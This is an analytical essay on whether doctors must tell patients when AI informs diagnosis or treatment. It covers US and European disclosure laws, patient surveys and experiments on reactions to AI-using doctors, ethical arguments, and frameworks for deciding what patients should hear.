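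Even if a court accepted a breach of the statute as proof of negligence, the patient would still have to show that the breach caused his injury. The court would ask what he would have done if his doctor had disclosed that she used AI, which is all the statute required. That disclosure alone would probably not have changed a prudent person's decision, so these laws are of limited use in a consent claim.

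A breach could still serve as evidence. An expert might testify that no reasonable Texas doctor ignores a disclosure law, although the defendant could answer that the law shows only what doctors must do to avoid a fine.

Obeying a disclosure law may not protect a doctor from consent claims. US courts generally treat compliance with a statute as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof of it. A Texas doctor who gives a patient the required notice may still have withheld a material risk if she knows that her AI tool performs badly for that patient and doesn't say so.

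European patients may have somewhat better prospects. German law lets people sue for breach of a statute meant to protect individuals, and a patient could argue that Article 26(11) of the AI Act is such a statute once it applies. In Italy, a patient could present the breach of Article 7 as an injury to self-determination, but she would have to prove serious consequences. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation, including for distress, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that the claimant must have suffered actual damage from the breach.

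### Could federal law override the state laws?

Tanner reports that US states considered more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and that 22 states had enacted 33 of them by the end of July. As of November, the US still had no comprehensive federal framework.

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and some members have tried to do so for AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this provision in July by a vote of 99 to 1. Congress was still considering AI legislation in May 2026, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026).

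In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked officials to identify state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing AI developers or users to disclose information. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so Texas doctors must still comply with SB 1188 unless Congress or a court intervenes.

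A First Amendment challenge to SB 1188 would probably fail. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required pregnancy clinics to post notices. It distinguished those notices from informed consent requirements, which regulate speech only as part of medical practice. SB 1188's rule that doctors must tell patients when they use AI to diagnose them resembles an informed consent requirement. HB 149's notice is somewhat more vulnerable, because a provider can give it on a web page with no connection to a particular treatment.

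Existing federal law on medical devices is also unlikely to override these statutes. It blocks some state requirements for devices, especially devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review. But SB 1188 regulates what doctors tell patients, not how devices are designed or labeled.

If Congress overrides state AI laws, the effect on patients will depend on the wording. The 2025 House proposal made an exception for laws that treat AI and other technology alike. A similar exception would probably preserve ordinary informed consent law, which applies to every treatment, but SB 1188 could be overridden because it singles out AI. The prostate patient in Texas would then have to argue that the chance of a wrong recommendation was a material risk.

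## What do patients want to know, and how do they react when told?

An argument about material risk depends partly on what patients care about. Surveys and experiments can show what people say they want to know about AI and how they react when they learn that a doctor uses it.

### Do patients know when doctors use AI?

Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults. When asked whether a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, 46 percent weren't sure, 37 percent said no, and only 16 percent said yes. People with postgraduate degrees were more likely to say yes than people who had not gone beyond high school (25 versus 11 percent), but just as likely to be unsure. Among all those who said yes, only 22 percent thought they understood very or extremely well how their provider had used it.

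Doctors give a very different account. In early 2026, 1,692 physicians took part in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). The AMA listed 17 uses of AI and asked which they currently incorporated into their practice. Of the 1,342 who answered, 72 percent chose at least one, and another 9 percent weren't sure which uses their practice offered. The AMA combined the two groups and described the 81 percent as physicians "reporting any awareness or use of AI". But in its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), it said that 81 percent "use AI in their practices".

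Comparing 81 percent with Pew's 16 percent exaggerates how much doctors keep from their patients. The most common use was summarizing medical research and standards of care (39 percent), and only 17 percent of physicians said they used AI to assist with diagnosis. A doctor who sometimes asks a chatbot about a guideline probably counts as a user, even if she treats most of her patients without AI. Still, some of the 37 percent of Americans who said no provider had used AI in their care are probably mistaken. Some doctors who said they don't use AI may be mistaken too, since a scanner can run a neural network without the doctor knowing.

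### Do patients want to be told?

Most Americans say they want to be told when AI is used in their care. In Pew's survey, 72 percent thought it very or extremely important that providers tell them, and only 7 percent thought it unimportant. In an earlier US survey, 63 percent said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified. The two surveys used different questions and answer options, so they don't show that demand has grown.

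Pew also asked about particular tasks. About 80 percent of Americans wanted to know if AI analyzed their scans, made a diagnosis or explained their lab results, but 72 percent also wanted to know if it took notes during an appointment, and 56 percent if it scheduled one. The use of AI for scheduling would almost never be material to a treatment decision, so patients' wish to be told a fact isn't enough to make it material. They may want to know about scheduling because they worry about privacy or dislike dealing with software.

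The wish is also more common in some groups than others. Among white adults, 86 percent wanted to know if AI made a diagnosis, compared with 64 percent of Black adults. (Only 18 percent of Black adults said they did not need to know. Most of the rest were unsure.)

Some people want more than notice that AI is being used. In Pew's survey, 63 percent wanted more say over whether providers use AI in their care, three times as many as were comfortable with the say they had. "More say" could mean a right to refuse AI or just a chance to discuss it. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* surveyed 21 members of patient and family advisory councils, who agreed strongly that all patients should be informed about how AI is used (4.48 on a scale from 1 to 5) but were neutral on whether patients need a way to opt out (3.33). These answers support notifying patients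 more than requiring their consent, but the group was tiny, and 17 of the 21 had at least a bachelor's degree.

People who want to know about AI don't necessarily object to it. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that most Americans are comfortable with AI input into their care if humans oversee it.

The patients most like the man in Cohen's example were divided about AI. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, asked 51 patients with localized prostate cancer at a Belgian hospital to imagine an AI tool that helps decide who needs a biopsy. In the survey, 71 percent agreed that AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45 percent would want such tools in their own care, and another 45 percent were uncertain.

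The researchers then interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians. Some patients saw no need for a doctor to mention AI. One said he wouldn't ask a plumber which tool he was using, and said of the doctor, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." But another patient wanted to know when AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. A third thought patients should be able to accept or refuse an intervention based partly on whether AI had been involved.

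The plumber comparison has the same weakness as Cohen's comparison with textbooks, because a plumber's tools, unlike the AI, don't recommend what to do. The comparison also depends on trust. About 90 percent of the surveyed patients rated their previous health care as good or very good, and patients with worse experiences might be less relaxed. Sixteen interviews can't show how common each view is, but they show that some patients facing this kind of decision don't want the information that most Americans tell pollsters they want.

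The Belgian physicians also disagreed with each other. Some thought telling patients about AI respected their autonomy. A radiologist feared it would "add confusion to the clarity of our report", and several physicians worried that false alarms would make patients anxious. By contrast, many of the doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* thought openness about AI was key to keeping patients' trust.

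In its 2026 survey, the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory changes by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it. New requirements to disclose AI to patients came last, just behind new consent requirements. Even doctors who favor a disclosure rule might rank it low on this question, because it gives them no assurance that a tool works, so the ranking doesn't show that doctors oppose telling patients.

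### How do people react to doctors who use AI?

Doctors have some reason to worry about how patients will react. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults made-up advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements said the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, while the rest didn't mention AI. Participants rated how willing they were to make an appointment from 1 to 5.

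| What the advertisement said about AI | Willingness to make an appointment | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.61 | 3.85 |
| Used for administration | 3.32 | 3.71 |
| Used for diagnosis | 3.16 | 3.66 |
| Used for treatment | 3.15 | 3.58 |

Willingness to make an appointment fell by between 0.28 and 0.41 standard deviations, a fairly small drop. Ratings of trustworthiness and empathy fell too. The differences between the three uses of AI were not statistically significant. Using AI for paperwork doesn't make a doctor worse at diagnosis, so participants seem to have reacted partly to the mention of AI itself and not only to a risk to their health.

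Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) call this reaction an "AI-use penalty" in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*. In their experiment, 1,030 US adults each rated three advertisements for doctors who either used AI for diagnosis and therapy or never used it. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. They were also less willing to make an appointment with these doctors or follow their treatment plans, and more likely to want a second opinion. After allowing for the other differences between advertisements, the statement about AI accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in willingness to make an appointment, but only 1 percent of the variation in how much participants would pay.

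The 2026 experiment may overstate what a doctor loses by disclosing. It compared a doctor who disclosed using AI with one who advertised never using it, which some participants may have seen as a selling point. A doctor who doesn't disclose usually says nothing, so the 2025 experiment made the more realistic comparison. Both experiments also gave participants little else to judge the doctor by. A patient who has known her doctor for ten years would probably give one sentence about AI less weight.

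The penalty was larger among participants under 45 on almost every measure, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. If the result holds up, the penalty may not fade as people who grew up with the technology replace older patients. Thinking less of a doctor who uses AI is evidently different from wanting to know about its use, because younger people aren't keener to be told. In Pew's survey, 68 percent of adults under 30 thought it very or extremely important that providers tell them about AI, compared with 76 percent of those 65 and over.

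How a doctor uses AI also affects how patients react. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 489 and 570 people in Germany, who imagined themselves as patients in four eye consultations. In some versions, the software only highlighted features of the retinal images. In others, it also suggested a diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed. In the first experiment, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.37 out of 7 when the software only highlighted features and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis.

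In the second experiment, this gap disappeared if the doctor examined the images before seeing the AI's suggestion. Mock jurors made a similar distinction when they judged the radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain. In written comments, participants in Schaffernak and colleagues' study worried that a mistaken AI would bias the doctor, a reasonable concern given the evidence on automation bias.

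Lower trust did not clearly make people reject the advice. In Schaffernak and colleagues' study, willingness to follow it was 5.62 when the software highlighted features and 5.42 when it suggested a diagnosis, a difference that was not statistically significant. In contrast, people who saw the advertisements were less willing to follow an AI-using doctor's treatment plan, but the advertisements compared using AI with never using it, while Schaffernak and colleagues compared two ways of using it. It is also harder to ignore a doctor who has just told you that your retina is detaching than to reject an unknown doctor's hypothetical plan.

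Patients may also react differently if they learn what the AI concluded. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 US adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor who consulted an AI assistant for a second opinion. Participants found Dr. Alex's assessment more credible when the assistant agreed with it. When the assistant disagreed, they perceived more medical uncertainty and thought the doctor was lazier. Patients may therefore think less of a doctor who tells them she has overruled the AI, even if she was right to do so.

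Colleagues can also think less of doctors who use AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians using AI face peer skepticism* reports that 276 clinicians in a randomized experiment rated doctors who relied mainly on AI as less skilled. They gave higher ratings to doctors who used AI only to verify a decision, and the highest to doctors who did not use it. Doctors may therefore keep quiet about using AI even if they think patients should know, which would slow the development of a professional custom of disclosure.

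### Which facts about AI do patients rate as important?

*Patient perspectives on informed consent for medical AI* (Park, 2024) tested whether patients see AI as comparable to a colleague the doctor consults. In June 2022, 1,000 South Koreans aged 20 to 69 each read five descriptions of a doctor recommending a procedure to check for cancer. The doctor had relied on a radiologist's reading of a scan in one description and on an AI's reading in the other four. The procedure was either a needle biopsy of the thyroid or open surgery for a suspected pancreatic tumor. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important various facts were to their decision.

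The ratings below are for the biopsy, with an AI tool that was in common use and performed about as well as an average radiologist.

| Information | Radiologist read the scan | AI read the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects of the procedure | 6.04 | 6.19 |
| Whether the doctor agreed with the radiologist or AI | 5.89 | 5.92 |
| Doctor's experience of diagnosing with their help | 5.60 | 5.89 |
| Radiologist's qualifications, or the AI's performance | 5.71 | 5.87 |
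| Short-term effects on quality of life | 5.68 | 5.83 |
| Whether the doctor used a radiologist or AI | 5.38 | 5.66 |
| How the AI works and how its developers trained it | – | 5.59 |
| Possibility of a diagnosis without the radiologist or AI | 5.22 | 5.55 |

Park compared the ratings of facts about AI with the rating of the procedure's short-term effects, the lowest-rated of the facts that doctors ordinarily disclose. The short-term effects scored 5.68 when a radiologist had read the scan. The use of AI scored about the same (5.66), and the AI's performance scored significantly higher (5.87). Park concludes that doctors should disclose AI use in diagnosis and tailor the details to the patient.

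This benchmark would also require doctors to disclose the radiologist's qualifications, which scored slightly above 5.68, yet most US courts don't require doctors to disclose even their own experience. Every rating in the table falls between 5.2 and 6.2, probably because participants could call every fact important without having to choose among them.

The difference between the two columns is better evidence. Participants rated knowing that the doctor had used AI as 0.29 points more important than knowing that she had consulted a radiologist. The gap is small, but it counts against the idea that patients see using AI as no different from consulting a colleague. The doctor's use of AI also made participants rate the procedure's benefits and side effects as more important, which may mean that it made them uneasy about the whole recommendation.

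Telling participants that the AI was in common use, or that it far outperformed an average radiologist, did not significantly change how important they thought the AI facts were. This is some evidence against Cohen's view that attitudes depend on how common people think AI is, although reading that a tool is common is different from getting used to it over several years.

### Would patients decide differently?

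A fact can be material even if it would not have changed the patient's decision. A patient might have wanted to weigh the AI's role and still have chosen the surgery, so evidence that people want to know about AI does little to prove causation.

The experiments by Reis and colleagues resemble Cohen's proposed test of materiality, but participants judged a doctor from an advertisement rather than accepting or refusing a treatment. Schaffernak and colleagues came closer to that test by asking whether people would follow specific medical advice. No participant in these experiments was asked to choose between two reasonable treatments for a serious disease, as the prostate patient had to.

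It is also unclear whether real patients would react more or less strongly than study participants. A made-up scenario draws attention to AI and may exaggerate its effect. But a participant with nothing at stake might be unconcerned by an AI recommendation that would worry him if he were facing an operation that could leave him incontinent. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, which concerned the diagnosis of a rash, warns that preferences in online experiments may not match real behavior and probably vary with the condition and its risk.

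Few researchers have studied patients who knew that AI had been part of their care. Baillie, Stewart-Lord and colleagues (2025), in *Patients', clinicians' and developers' perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, cite a review in which only 10 percent of studies included people with experience of AI tools. They interviewed nine patients and 16 clinicians at two English hospitals that had tried out AI for reading heart scans. The patients hoped that AI would reduce mistakes and waiting times. They also worried, much more than the clinicians did, that doctors would come to accept the AI's results without checking them. Eight of the nine patients had volunteered for a trial of the software, so they were probably more open to AI than most patients.

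Together, the studies moderately support the claim that the use of AI is material when it suggests a diagnosis or treatment. Large majorities say they want to know, and mentioning AI changes how people judge a doctor. A jury in a state that follows *Canterbury* could reasonably rely on this evidence. The support is weaker if the doctor forms her own view first. A court that takes the normative view of the reasonable patient could also dismiss part of the penalty for using AI as prejudice, since people penalized doctors even for using it in their paperwork.

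### Do patients care about error rates?

Pew asked people whether they wanted to know about the use of AI, not whether they wanted to know how often it is wrong. Park's participants rated the AI's performance as more important than the fact that the doctor had used AI, but they didn't see an error rate.

The closest evidence comes from Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*. They showed 340 US patients 16 pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. For each pair, participants chose the version they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The labels varied in eight ways, including the app's accuracy (sensitivity and specificity).

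| Difference between labels | Increase in chance of trusting the app (percentage points) | Increase in chance of using it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| High accuracy instead of low | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Mentions a clinician's oversight | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Mentions regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Mentions benefit over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Validation on outside data instead of the developers' own | 2.8 | 3.6 |

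Accuracy figures therefore influence choices about as much as a clinician's oversight does. This is better evidence of materiality than a survey answer, because participants had to trade accuracy against other advantages. But it does not show that an error rate would change a decision about surgery. A man who turns down an operation because the AI might be wrong takes a risk with his cancer, whereas choosing the more accurate of two otherwise similar apps has no downside.

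The effect also depended on health literacy. High accuracy increased the chance of using the app by 21.4 points among people with high health literacy, but by only 7.7 points among those with low health literacy. The second group may care less about errors, or may not have understood the figures. If they didn't understand them, a doctor who only recites a tool's sensitivity and specificity would do little to help the patients who most need it.

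What participants prefer to know also doesn't reliably show which facts they need. Participants gave little weight to outside validation, perhaps because few people know how often a tool does worse on new patients. Neither Park nor Zhu and colleagues tested how people respond when told that a tool makes more errors for patients like them. Patients have a stronger legal argument for hearing this than any other part of the tool's error profile.

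## Should consent law be extended to AI?

Most patients say they want to know when a doctor uses AI, but consent law seldom requires the doctor to tell them. This gap alone is a weak reason to change the law. A duty to disclose would take up time in the consultation and might scare patients away from tools that would help them. Hospitals could also cite a signed form in their defense when a tool fails.

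### Are the risks serious enough to mention?

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener argues that doctors are sometimes required to tell patients about the risks of using AI. He applies the ordinary test for disclosing risks, which considers how bad a harm is and how likely it is, to three weaknesses of AI. Attackers can alter a scan too subtly for a person to notice, causing a program to report cancer in healthy tissue. A program can also work systematically worse for some groups, or rely on an assumption that holds for most patients but not for the one being treated.

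The standard example of such a mismatch is a model that predicted which patients would die of pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. That was accurate for the hospitals that supplied the data, but only because they treated asthmatic patients so aggressively. A doctor who relied on the model to send an asthmatic patient home would withhold the treatment that had made the risk low.

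Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, calls this the risk-based argument and gives three replies. One is that its supporters exaggerate some of the risks. People who tamper with medical images mostly want to commit insurance fraud, and simple detectors catch known attacks with an AUC above 0.98. Ransomware has shut down operating rooms and harmed patients, yet nobody expects doctors to warn patients about it. This reply seems right, and a doctor also has no way to estimate the chance of an attack on her hospital.

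Hatherley's second reply is that hospitals should give an unreliable tool a very narrow role or not use it at all. They can test it silently, audit it for bias and keep monitoring it after launch. This is the right answer for the pneumonia model, since no warning would make it sensible to send asthmatic patients home. But a tool can pass every check and still make mistakes. A hospital might reasonably keep using the screening tool from the earlier example because it reduced the total number of missed cases, even though it served one group badly. Better testing would measure the remaining risk to patients but wouldn't remove it.

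The third reply is that doctors have biases too and don't have to disclose them. Kiener answers that patients already know people are prejudiced but tend to expect machines to be neutral, so silence about AI is more misleading. Hatherley doubts that biased software is more dangerous than a biased doctor, because experts often distrust algorithms and may be readier to act on their own prejudices. But the experiments on automation bias show that clinicians also follow wrong AI advice, so neither tendency settles which is more dangerous.

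A better reason to treat programs and radiologists differently is that hospitals can measure a program's bias more easily. The same program may read thousands of scans, while few hospitals know how one radiologist's miss rate varies by patient race. If a hospital had that figure, the reasoning in *Johnson v. Kokemoor* suggests that patients should hear it too.

### Should patients be able to refuse AI?

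The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have defended a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. If patients have this right, doctors must tell them when AI is involved, because patients can't refuse something they don't know about. Hatherley distinguishes a weak version of the right, which covers only care that AI plans entirely by itself, from a strong version, which covers any involvement of AI. The weak version would help a patient whose retinal images will be read only by software, but the prostate patient would need the strong version.

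Ploug and Holm base the strong version partly on a right to act on rational concerns about the future. A patient might worry that a few companies will monopolize diagnosis. Hatherley objects that this would let patients refuse far too much. People have had rational concerns about managed care for decades, but that doesn't give each patient a right to care outside it. Under such a right, a hospital would also have to keep older scanners for patients who refused any machine that contains a neural network. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right to refuse but rejects this basis for it, because somebody would have to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was rational.

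Existing law gives patients less than Ploug and Holm want. In the UK, a patient can refuse treatment because she distrusts the AI behind it. But *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* points out that professionals decide how to process her samples, so it is less clear whether she can stop a laboratory from using AI on her slides. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* finds that neither EU nor Council of Europe law contains an explicit right to avoid automated medical decisions.

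A narrower right would depend on why the patient objects. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that autonomy doesn't give patients control over every aid to a doctor's thinking, but that some objections have a firmer basis. For example, a patient may not want her record sent to an outside company, or may doubt that anyone has tested the model on people like her. On this view, clinicians should respect a refusal where that is safe and feasible, but they don't have to run a parallel system without AI. This seems more workable than the strong right, and it doesn't require anyone to assess a patient's politics.

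Ploug and Holm have also proposed a right to contest an AI diagnosis, which may be more useful to patients than a right to refuse it. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), they argue that a patient needs information about the data the system used, its possible biases, its performance, and how it and the clinicians divided the work. This supports disclosing the error profile, because a patient can't effectively challenge a recommendation without knowing how often such recommendations are wrong. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (2023), they add a right to a second opinion, which need not come from a physician.

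The prostate patient could already have asked another doctor for an opinion, but he had no particular reason to because he thought the advice was his own doctor's. Telling him about the AI and its performance would therefore give him most of what he needs to contest the recommendation, even if the hospital were not obliged to plan his care without AI.

Requiring patients' permission to use AI would go further than notifying them. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a focus-group study, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should need permission for each type of suture, and whether they should switch if the patient preferred another. This is a good objection to giving patients a veto over every tool, but a weaker one to notification, which leaves the choice of suture to the surgeon.

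### Is AI material, and does silence threaten autonomy?

Hatherley rejects two further arguments for disclosure. One is the materiality argument, which Findley and colleagues made in 2020. They argued that AI is material if learning about it would lead many patients to change their decisions. Hatherley has three objections to this argument, in addition to Cohen's comparison of AI with a doctor's other sources.

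Patients' preferences alone can't determine what a doctor must tell them. In a homophobic society, many people might refuse care from a gay doctor, but that wouldn't oblige the doctor to disclose their sexuality. This is a strong objection to relying only on surveys, but it doesn't apply to disclosing error rates, because the chance of a wrong diagnosis bears directly on the patient's health.

Hatherley also wrote that there was no evidence that people distrust doctors who use algorithms, as opposed to the algorithms themselves. Experiments by Reis and colleagues have since provided some evidence that people distrust these doctors.

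The remaining objection is that the reasonable patient is a normative standard, and such a patient would not irrationally prefer human judgment to a more accurate algorithm. But in the earlier example, doctors missed more cases in one group with the AI than without it, so it would be sensible for a woman in that group to prefer a doctor who did not use it.

The autonomy argument starts from the values that developers build into software. Hatherley cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favored treatments likely to prolong life over those likely to preserve its quality. A patient who dreads a missed cancer might also want a lower alarm threshold than the developers chose. Hatherley replies that textbooks and doctors' advice also reflect values, and that patients lose little if the doctor knows what values the software contains and discusses the options properly. That condition is demanding,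 because a doctor who has never seen a tool's documentation may not know what its developers designed it to favor.

Supporters of the autonomy argument also worry that a doctor can't explain advice from a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. Hatherley replies that disclosing the use of AI wouldn't help, because the doctor could still say only that the AI made the recommendation. But the patient would at least learn that the doctor can't explain the advice, and might decide to see someone else.

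Cohen discusses a broader proposal that the bioethicist Howard Brody made in 1989. Under Brody's "transparency standard", a doctor would think aloud in language the patient understands, and would therefore have to mention AI if her advice was partly based on it. Cohen finds this interesting but notes that it would also make doctors disclose their reliance on colleagues and journal articles, which they rarely do now. Courts that adopted the standard would change consent law for all of medicine, not just for AI.

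Even if all of Hatherley's objections succeeded, they would show only that a doctor who says nothing does no moral wrong. Hatherley deliberately leaves open whether telling the patient would be better, and considers only decision-support tools that stop learning once they are in use. A medical board could accept the whole argument and still advise doctors to disclose, perhaps to protect trust. Ellertson and Sharp (2025) warn in *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency* that patients may interpret secrecy as disrespectful or self-interested.

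### Could disclosure become an excuse?

Hatherley's most practical concern is that disclosure could protect everyone except the patient. A hospital that installed a poor tool could say that the patient knew about it, and a doctor could treat a brief notice as proof that she had done her duty.

In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) note that consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, as when a patient agrees to let a surgeon cut her. But they argue that it can't justify using a tool the doctor has good reason to think is faulty, because the patient can neither assess nor correct the fault. Hospitals owe patients safe, effective and fair care whatever the patients have signed.

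A patient can decline to talk to a chatbot that screens for depression before a therapy appointment, but neither she nor her doctor can usually opt out of a sepsis alert built into the electronic record. The hospital needs good evidence for both tools before using them, and it should consider consent only once it has that evidence. Consent suits the chatbot better because the patient has a real choice.

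This is convincing for tools that a doctor thinks are faulty, but less so for tools untested on patients like the doctor's own. Patients sometimes agree to unproven treatments when the alternatives are poor. A woman who would otherwise wait weeks for a radiologist may reasonably accept an AI reading if she knows it is uncertain. Spector-Bagdady and London's argument is also compatible with telling patients about AI, because their objection is to using consent as a substitute for evidence.

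The law already limits the use of consent as a defense. A patient who accepts the risks of properly performed surgery doesn't accept the risk of negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a form in which a patient had given up the right to sue a hospital for negligence. A notice that AI makes mistakes would therefore probably not protect a hospital that carelessly chose a bad tool.

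But a signed notice could discourage an injured patient from calling a lawyer. Legislators could reduce this effect by stating in any disclosure law that notice is no defense to negligence. A signed notice would also defeat a consent claim if the patient suffered exactly the error the doctor had described and nobody had been negligent. Disclosure works this way for any treatment, and it is fair only if the patient had enough information and a real alternative.

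### Three ways to decide what patients should hear

Several writers favor disclosing some AI tools to patients, but not all. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, offer a disclosure framework for tools that work under human oversight. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, they believe that disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients.

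Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* presents a two-factor framework for deciding whether to ask patients for consent, tell them that AI is being used, or do neither. The first factor is the risk of physical harm, including how likely an error is to reach the patient. The second is whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to act on the information, either by opting out or by changing their behavior to protect their interests.

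Susannah Rose and Devora Shapiro sort AI tools by whether they need formal consent, only notification, or neither. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* lists their five criteria: how autonomous the system is, how far it departs from standard practice, how much it interacts with patients, the clinical risk, and the administrative burden of obtaining consent. Kusterbeck quotes Rose as saying that doctors may not need to notify patients about a tool that does not change their care. A tool that would significantly change the treatment plan calls for formal consent.

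Sara Gerke's "proportionate transparency" is simpler. The more the AI influences treatment, the greater the doctor's duty to explain it, according to Medical Economics.

Mello describes a case that shows how these approaches can differ. A tool called VitalSign checks 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse if the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25 percent. Before the hospital introduced it, nurses screened patients at the start of every shift. A surgical patient, Mr. Park, has unusual vital signs because of his other conditions. He develops sepsis, but the tool sends no alert. By the time his nurse notices, he is severely ill, and he dies.

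The table applies the three approaches to VitalSign and to the prostate patient's AI. The classifications are inferences from the stated criteria.

| Approach | Sepsis alert | Recommendation to have prostate surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and ability to act (Mello, Char and Xu) | Grave harm, but little the patient can do: a weak case for individual disclosure | Grave harm and a real alternative: tell him, and perhaps ask him |
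| Three tiers (Rose and Shapiro) | Notification, or neither if it changes nothing | Notification if the doctor decides for herself; formal consent if the AI significantly changes the plan |
| Proportionate transparency (Gerke) | Little explanation if it only prompts a check; more if it triggers treatment | Detailed explanation if the doctor usually follows the AI |

All three approaches support telling the prostate patient about the AI if his doctor follows its advice. They differ if the AI recommends surveillance and the doctor overrules it. Gerke's approach then seems to require little explanation, because the AI didn't influence the treatment. Rose and Shapiro's criteria might not require any, because the plan stayed the same. The framework of Mello, Char and Xu handles this case best, because the patient could still act on the information by waiting or asking another doctor.

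Mr. Park's case shows a similar weakness in judging a tool by its visible influence. VitalSign did nothing, so his doctors would have seen no effect on his treatment. But nurses may have watched him less closely because they expected it to warn them. He was probably too ill to do anything about this himself, but a relative who knew that the nurses relied on software might have spoken up sooner, so the patient needn't be the only person able to act.

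A hospital could mention the alert in its admission papers. Kenneth Iserson, an emergency physician whom Kusterbeck quotes, thinks treatment consent forms can cover most uses of AI, but Spector-Bagdady and London are less enthusiastic. Patients rarely read these forms and often have to sign them to receive care there. A line in an admission form would have done little for Mr. Park. He would have benefited more if the hospital had tested VitalSign on patients with unusual vital signs and told nurses to keep screening them.

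None of these approaches clearly gives patients the tool's error profile. Mello's slides recommend telling patients that AI is in use, what it does, roughly how it works and what part the clinician plays. They also recommend explaining why the organization thinks the tool improves care, how it monitors performance in subgroups, and any choice the patient has. A patient could hear all of this and still not learn that the monitoring had found that the tool missed 25 percent of cases in people like her.

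### Courts, legislatures, professional bodies or regulators?

Courts could extend consent law without waiting for new legislation. Koliou and colleagues note that legal analyses from the US, the UK and Germany suggest existing concepts, such as material risk and reasonable alternatives, can accommodate AI. Consent law has the advantage of focusing on the individual patient's decision. It can require a doctor to disclose an error rate that matters to a man choosing between surgery and surveillance, without requiring the same disclosure to a patient whose decision doesn't depend on it.

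Cohen would cautiously extend consent law to AI where the doctor lacks good reason to trust the AI, or where hospital policy or an insurer's payment rules restrict the doctor's freedom to reject its recommendation. The second extension is a good one for courts to adopt, because a patient who asks for a doctor's advice assumes that she is free to give it. If his insurer will pay only for the treatment the AI recommended, he needs to know that to interpret her recommendation.

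But lawsuits are a poor way to improve AI tools. They come only after an injury, and most patients would struggle to prove causation. Cohen also doubts that consent law should substitute for regulation, and thinks premarket review is a more plausible remedy for problems such as the cost-based algorithm's bias against Black patients.

The argument for regulation is strongest for tools like VitalSign, which patients can't meaningfully refuse. A regulator can demand evidence before anyone uses the tool, and a hospital can audit it afterwards. Approval helps the prostate patient less. A regulator might reasonably approve a tool that is right four times in five, but the patient still has to decide whether to accept a one in five chance of unnecessary surgery. The FDA also doesn't review many predictive tools.

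Consent law can make regulation more effective. Doctors often use products in ways that their labels don't cover, and Cohen expects them to do the same with AI. If doctors had to tell a patient when a tool's label excluded people like that patient, they would have a reason to read the label. Cohen also notes that a duty to disclose can change what doctors and hospitals do even if patients don't understand the disclosure. A hospital might not buy a tool whose weaknesses its doctors would be embarrassed to describe.

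Professional bodies can explain how to talk to patients in more detail than a court or legislature can, and they can revise their advice as tools improve. Gerke's approach suits this kind of guidance because doctors can judge how much explanation is proportionate, but it would be unfair to fine them under a rule that vague. The two factors from Mello, Char and Xu suit a hospital committee, and Mello recommends that hospitals set a notification policy for each tool. However, doctors write most professional rules, and they may underestimate what patients want to know.

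Legislation can impose a clear duty without requiring an injured patient to prove causation. It can also cover hospitals and developers, and Cohen suggests that legislators may be more willing than courts to rely on surveys of patients. The danger, as the current statutes show, is that doctors end up giving everyone the same uninformative notice. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* offers a better trigger for the duty. It treats AI's influence as material when its output is a reason for choosing, excluding or prioritizing an option, or for deciding how urgent care is. This would cover the prostate recommendation and a sepsis alert that goes off, but not a spelling aid.

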